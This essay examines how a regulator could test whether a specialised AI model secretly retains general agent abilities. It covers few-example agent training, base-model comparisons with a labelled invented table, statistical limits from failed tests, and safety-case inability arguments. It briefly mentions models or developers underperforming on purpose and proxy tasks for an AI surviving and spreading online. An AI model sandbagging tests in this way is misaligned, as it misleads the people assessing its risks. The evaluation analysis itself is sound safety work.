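Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a trained model, such as giving it tools or training it further. They ran no experiments of their own, but estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, although further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

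*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has since measured directly how few examples agent training might need. It used 78, each a full record of GPT-5 and a PhD student completing a software or research task together. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 came from code changes on GitHub. The records average 42,400 tokens, so the whole set contains only about 3.3 million.

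The team trained two general models from Z.ai, GLM-4.5 with 355 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion. They tested them on AgencyBench, which then had ten tasks, each with several parts. In one task, the model builds a simple chat program and then adds features such as user accounts and search. The model gets up to three rounds per task. Its score is the average of three measures: how many requirements it meets on the first try, how many tasks it completes, and how many rounds it has left when it succeeds.

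| Model | Agent training | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | None added | 45.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 78 LIMI examples | 73.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 10,000 coding examples | 47.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7,610 web examples | 36.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 260 examples from another agent collection | 29.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None added | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78 LIMI examples | 34.3 |

The choice of examples mattered far more than their number, and two of the alternative sets made GLM-4.5 worse. A regulator who trained a domain model on one set of agent examples and saw no improvement might therefore have used the wrong examples.

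The gain looks smaller on other tests. Xiao and colleagues also ran GLM-4.5 on seven measures of coding and tool use. Their published averages rise from 43.0 to 57.2, but these include AgencyBench. The seven scores alone average 42.1 before training and 45.6 after. When the researchers removed the tool environment, the average rose only from 48.7 to 50.0. The training helped most on AgencyBench, which covers the same two kinds of work as the training examples. *AgencyBench* (2026) describes a later version of the benchmark with 32 scenarios, but they all take place on a computer.

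LIMI shows even less about narrow models, because GLM-4.5 was already a strong general agent. Its tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time, and its developers had designed it for agent tasks. The 78 examples probably taught it to make better use of abilities it already had. The results for the smaller model fit this explanation. The gap between the two models' scores grew from 28 points to 39, whereas one would expect it to shrink if the examples had supplied the missing ability. Even after training, the smaller model scored below the larger one's starting point.

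This does not show that 78 examples would turn a protein predictor into an agent. ether0 would be a more informative subject because it was built on a general language model but has lost the ability to follow instructions. An experiment on it with varied multi-step tasks would come much closer to what a regulator needs to know.

### Comparing the model with its own base

When a domain model has a general base, the regulator can use that base as a yardstick:

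1. Run the base and the domain model on the same agent tasks, with the same scaffolds and budgets.
2. Give both models the same modest amount of agent training, using examples chosen in advance.
3. Run both again on tasks unlike the training examples.

The base model needs the extra training too, because otherwise the tester can't tell how much any model would gain from it. Chung and colleagues obtained three of the four results this requires, but they did not train Qwen3-32B on the 100 records.

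The table shows five invented outcomes, as numbers of varied tasks completed out of 100:

| Domain model | Base | Domain model | Base after agent training | Domain model after agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 57 | 66 | 64 |
| Model D | 60 | 4 | 66 | 61 |
| Model E | 60 | 4 | 66 | 8 |
| Model F | 5 | 3 | 40 | 38 |
| Model G | 30 | 45 | 38 | 55 |

Model C kept its general abilities, so it is a general agent with specialist knowledge. Models D and E look equally narrow until they receive agent training. Model D then turns out to have been a general agent all along, as the Goedel prover may have been, while Model E hardly improves. Model E has the best case for an exemption, though training on different examples might still reveal abilities that this training missed.

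Model F's base model was weak, so there was little agent ability for its specialised training to hide. The agent training seems to have taught both models something new. This should not reassure the regulator, because anyone with the weights could give the models the same training. Model G became a better agent through its specialised training, and the same could happen to a theorem prover that learns by calling a checker and correcting its own mistakes.

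The last column matters most for deciding whether a model is narrow, because the danger is much the same whether a small amount of training recovered an old ability or taught a new one. The comparison with the base shows how much agency an exemption would add to the world. If Model D's base is already free to download, refusing the exemption would not stop anyone from obtaining a general agent. If the base is secret, publishing Model D could give the public an agent that nobody outside the company had before.

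Much depends on how the regulator chooses the agent training. Given the results so far, 100 to 1,000 examples would be a reasonable start, but LIMI's failures suggest trying several different sets. Some examples should show the model not using its tools, so that it doesn't pick up the same habit as the Goedel prover.

The tester should also save and test several checkpoints. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), researchers trained a small language model as an agent in five fields and tested every saved checkpoint. In each field, other checkpoints solved some tasks that the best one failed. Some of these differences may be luck, since many attempts usually solve more tasks than one attempt does, but the final version of a model is not always the most capable. Results for individual tasks are also worth keeping because, as *HyperRepair* (2026) notes, an overall score can hide gains on some examples and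 losses on others.

### Models with no general base

A weather or DNA model trained from scratch on its own kind of data has no general base model to compare it with, and no earlier ability to follow instructions for training to restore. LIMI's examples would be useless for it because it can't read text. A developer would first have to add a text input and teach the network to process language, which would probably take far more than a few thousand examples. The model's low agent score still proves little by itself, but a regulator has much less reason to suspect a hidden general agent.

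The regulator would have to check that the whole system was trained this way. BioReason, which Narayanan and colleagues mention, joins a DNA model to a language model. An applicant could truthfully describe the DNA part as narrow, but the language model has general abilities. The tester should therefore compare the whole system with that language model.

A regulator could also ask why an applicant needs a language model at all. MolE, a model that represents molecules as graphs, scored within TxGemma-Predict's margin of error on 15 of the 22 drug tasks on which Wang and colleagues compared them. A company that needed only those predictions could apply with a model like MolE and avoid most of the questions about hidden abilities. Making the same choice for reaction prediction, where ether0 did much better with little data, could reduce accuracy considerably.

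## How much does a failed test prove?

One success in any scaffold shows that a model has an ability, as long as nobody left the answer in a file or wrote the solution into the instructions. A claim that the model can't act as an open-ended agent is harder to support, because it also covers scaffolds, prompts and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

A failed test doesn't show how much more the model could do with better elicitation, a difference testers call the *elicitation gap*. A model, or the developer who prepares it for testing, might also underperform on purpose.

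A failed test can still be good evidence. Someone who searches a small flat for a cat and finds nothing can be fairly sure it isn't there, but the same search in a forest would prove little. How much a failed test proves likewise depends on how much the tester tried and on what else they know about the model.

### No successes in 60 tasks

Suppose a model fails all 60 tasks in a test. Let *p* be the share of such tasks it can really do. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it fails all 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

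(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true rate is therefore below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick estimate of this limit.

A model that can do one in 25 such jobs would still fail all 60 tasks about 9% of the time. If its developer privately ran it on five separate sets of 60 tasks, the model would have a 36% chance of failing every task in at least one set, and the developer could submit only that set's results. The regulator therefore needs to choose the tasks and see every run.

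The tasks may not be independent. Suppose they fall into 12 families of five, and in one family every task begins with logging in to the same booking site. A model that can't log in fails all five for the same reason. If the tasks in each family always succeed or fail together, the tester has really seen only 12 results:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The limit has risen from 5% to 22% with no change in the score. Most real tests probably fall somewhere in between. A common approximation divides the 60 tasks by 1 + 4*r*, where *r* is the correlation between tasks in the same family:

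| Correlation within a family | Equivalent number of independent tasks | 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 33 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The tester can't estimate the correlation from this test, because a model that fails everything produces no variation to measure. They could instead look at how other models did on the same tasks. If those models tended to pass or fail whole families, the last row is the safest assumption.

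Repeating each task doesn't solve the problem. Six runs of every task would give 360 failures, and treating these as independent would lower the limit to 0.8%, which is far too optimistic. For this reason, Starace kept the three attempts at each question together as a block when calculating the uncertainty in the GAIA scores.

All these limits apply only to tasks like those in the sample. If the 60 tasks were software repairs, the result puts no limit on the model's success rate at purchasing or scheduling. NIST, the US standards institute, has published statistical methods for estimating a language model's accuracy beyond the questions in a benchmark, but even these work only if the benchmark resembles the wider set of questions.

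The limits also apply only to the scaffold, prompts and budget that the tester used. Even if ten thousand failures put a very tight limit on the model's success rate in one scaffold, they would put no limit on its success rate in another.

### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but no test can establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out a model's full capabilities. Both were at MIRI, whose draft treaty contains the exemption clause discussed earlier.

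The main example is from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then built a new scaffold, with which the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A statistician with only the first result could have calculated a narrow interval around 5%, which would have been accurate for the original scaffold but far below what the model could do with a better one.

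Barnett and Thiergart also warn about near misses, where a model has most of the skills a task requires and might pick up the rest from examples in its prompt. A pass-or-fail score does not show this, since a model that books the train but forgets to send the ticket gets the same zero as one that never opens the timetable. A tester can reduce this problem by recording how far each failed run got.

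The argument is weaker where the danger comes from people misusing the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could, in principle, assess misuse if they were better than potential attackers at finding what a model can do. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. The claim an applicant needs is mostly about misuse, since it concerns what other people could build with modest effort. But if the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can try everything the testers tried, and they have more time.

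Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a capability is not, "on its own", strong evidence that a model lacks it. Safety cases are meant to supply the rest of the argument.

### Arguing from inability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an *inability argument*, an argument that a system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways of causing the outcome. It then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safer to set and which the system should be able to complete if it could carry out the attack. For example, to test whether a system could survive and spread on the internet, the team might ask it to open an account on a website that pays for small jobs.

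The developer must then support five claims:

1. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the strategies on the list.
2. The system fails them even after further training on examples of people doing them.
3. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
4. The system will stay incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
5. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the people who might misuse the system.

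Clymer and colleagues add a *margin of safety*, in which testers also set easier versions of the tasks. If the model fails those too, a future scaffold would have to improve the model a great deal to make it dangerous.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the same idea to cyberattacks. They start with the easiest attack that could do serious harm, because a model incapable of it is unlikely to manage harder ones. They divide the overall claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model is bad at, and people outside may have elicitation methods or training data that the testers lack. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to allow for this.

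Starting an agency test with the easiest tasks is risky because a model could fail tasks that people find easy and still pass harder ones. METR found that agents that solve long programming problems can still fail to organise a simple party. The easier tasks therefore need to be easier for the model.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Clymer and colleagues accept that further training can fail to bring out an ability, for instance because the examples are too few, too similar or based on a method that doesn't suit the system. They say researchers don't yet understand well when such training can be trusted. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims could be false. The two sides mainly disagree over whether anyone can support the assumptions well enough.

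Moderate doubts about each assumption add up quickly. If a regulator is 90% confident in each of the five assumptions, and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only 59% confident that all five are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in future safety cases, which would at least make the combined doubt visible.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but expect them to stop working as AI becomes more powerful, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Narrow models have an advantage here because a weather model, for example, is far from able to automate that much work.

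A developer might prefer to argue that its model has no goals of its own. Clymer and colleagues list this "non-agency" among the properties that could make a system trustworthy. But it wouldn't support the claim an applicant needs, because a language model without goals of its own may still pursue whatever goal a user types in.

### A protein model and a drug-development model

The table applies the five claims to two models. One is a protein-structure predictor trained from scratch on proteins. The other is a language model for drug development that, like TxGemma-Predict, is built on a general-purpose model.

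| Claim | Protein-structure predictor | Drug-development language model |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks fit | Hard to support: the model can't read an ordinary job, so testers must add a controller | Easier: testers can give it varied jobs in writing |
| It fails even after further training | Testers would first have to add a way for text to get in and out | Testers must try it, since a theorem prover regained tool use after 100 examples |
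| Training brings out any ability | Uncertain, but nothing in its history suggests a hidden general ability | Uncertain, and its base model had general abilities that may survive |
| It stays incapable | Plausible for the weights alone, though anyone could add a controller | Doubtful if others can train the weights |
| The red team is good enough | Plausible: there are few obvious ways to make an agent of it | Hard to support: many people build scaffolds for language models |

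The argument works fairly well for the protein predictor. The testers could translate a very simple job, such as choosing the correct button out of two, into a form the model accepts. If the model did no better than an untrained copy, even after both received the same training, it would be far from able to run a purchasing department. But the evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from knowing what the model takes in, what it returns and what its developer trained it on, and the failed tests add little.

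The drug model is much harder to clear. Even if it fails every job on the list, including the easy versions, a few hundred training examples might restore what its base model could do. Task difficulty alone would then overstate its margin of safety, so the testers should also measure that margin in training effort, by recording how much training they gave the model and whether its scores were still rising when they stopped.

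If the drug model still failed after a serious attempt at such training, the inability argument would be reasonable, although training on different examples might still succeed. TxGemma-Chat would be a poor candidate for this argument because it kept more of its general abilities.

### What current guidance asks of testers

An inability argument depends on good elicitation, and several organisations have published guidance on it. METR (2024) recommends that testers improve the model's performance on development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks with a suitable budget and number of runs. In its summary of the guidelines, METR hopes that a small experienced team could do the elicitation within a month. Testers look for failures that would be easy to fix and correct for them. METR admits that this may underestimate a model if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, and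 overestimate it if testers excuse real failures.

The guidelines don't specify whether a protein predictor's failure to read its instructions is a fixable fault or a real failure. Testers who treat it as a fixable fault have to build a text input, and much of what they then test is their own addition. If they treat it as a real failure, the model scores zero, but that score is uninformative.

The UK's AI Security Institute lists techniques including prompting the model to think strategically, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using agent scaffolds.

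The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a higher standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The techniques given as examples include further training, scaffolding, tools and more computation at test time. A regulator could adapt this requirement to define "modest effort", because it bases the effort required of the tester on what a particular kind of outsider could do.

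CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Few domain models would come under it, because the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model its developer adapted for one task may still count as general-purpose. The drug-development model might therefore qualify as general-purpose, but it would probably not be advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

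The most detailed recent advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends that testers treat elicitation as an experiment and record each change, the reason for it and its effect. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft for language models that NIST opened for comment. It does not cover agent tests, although the network expects many of the same practices to apply to them.

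Much of this advice assumes a language model:

| What the guidance asks for | Does it assume a language model? | What it could mean for other models |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and more reasoning effort | Yes | Translating the task into the model's own kind of input |
| Tools and an agent scaffold | Usually | A search program that acts on the model's predictions |
| More computation at test time | No | More search for a chess engine or a theorem prover |
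| Several answers, keeping the best | No, but the model must be able to give different answers | Small changes to the input |
| Further training | No | Examples in a form the model can take in |
| Separate tasks for tuning and scoring | No | The same |
| A record of every setting tried | No | The same |
| Reading the transcripts of failed runs | Partly | Checking logs of actions and predictions, which contain no written reasoning |

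ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework that extends beyond language models to statistical machine-learning models. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, so a regulator would still have to decide what counts as good elicitation for a protein model.

Setting tasks aside for tuning leaves fewer for the earlier calculation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 60 tasks, that leaves 12 to 18 for the final score. If the model fails them all, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 22% with 12 tasks and 15% with 18, even if every task is independent.

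However, the split is mainly meant to stop a tester from inflating the score by adjusting the prompts to particular tasks. If the model also failed every tuning task under every setting, including the final one, the score has not been inflated. The tester can then count those failures too and return to the 5% limit for 60 independent tasks. If the model passes a tuning task, the split is necessary because the tester may have worked the solution into the scaffold.

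### Failures in published studies

An applicant may also cite published studies in which AI systems failed at agent tasks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows why a regulator should read these carefully. It identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared the models tested with the best ones available at the time of testing.

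The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Among the 12,668 papers that could be placed on this scale, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to the frontier grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when their tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would have become successes.

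The details missing from the papers may matter more to a regulator than the gap itself. Only 18.4% of the papers that the researchers could read in full stated the testing date. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The audit compares different language models, while an exemption applies to one fixed set of weights. A frozen protein model doesn't fall behind in the same way, but the software and language models that others can connect to it keep improving. If a study found that a protein model paired with a language model made a poor agent, the regulator needs to know which language model it used, because a newer one could change the result.

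### What the model's design adds

A test covers only the tasks and settings that someone tried. A fact about the model's design can rule out a whole class of behaviour in every scaffold, but only as long as the fact stays true, so the regulator also has to ask what it would take to change the design.

One such fact is that the model has no output that can issue commands. A weather model returns only a forecast, so it can't send an email by itself, whatever the input or budget. An inspector can confirm this from the code and the network's final layer without running any tasks. But this no longer holds if a program turns the model's predictions into actions, as in the greenhouse, or if someone trains a new output layer.

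A narrow output is also less of a barrier to acting as an agent if the model can read anything. A language model that can only answer yes or no can still choose among 1,024 commands by answering ten questions, because each answer halves the number left. The lack of a command output is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't act as an agent if it is a weather model, whose input is also narrow, than if it is a language model.

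If a model reads text, its lack of memory between steps is almost no evidence that it is narrow. Without memory, the model can't keep track of a goal or remember what it has already tried, but a scaffold can fix this by giving it a record of earlier steps. The lack of memory is better evidence for a model whose input is a fixed grid, because the grid has no obvious place for the record. Even then, a search program could keep the record itself.

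If a model was trained only on data from a single field, the regulator has a reason to expect it to fail on tasks outside the test, in line with the theorem by Richens and colleagues. Further training on other data would remove that reason, and connecting the model to a language model would supply the knowledge it lacks.

The source of the training data is harder to check than the other two facts, because the evidence is in the developer's records and data from one field can cover more than the field's name suggests. Hospital records may include staff rotas, supply orders and letters as well as diagnoses, so a model trained on them could learn a good deal about administration. The inspector also has to trace the weights back to an untrained network. If the developer started from a general language model, the training data came from more than one field, even if every example the developer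 added was about medicine.
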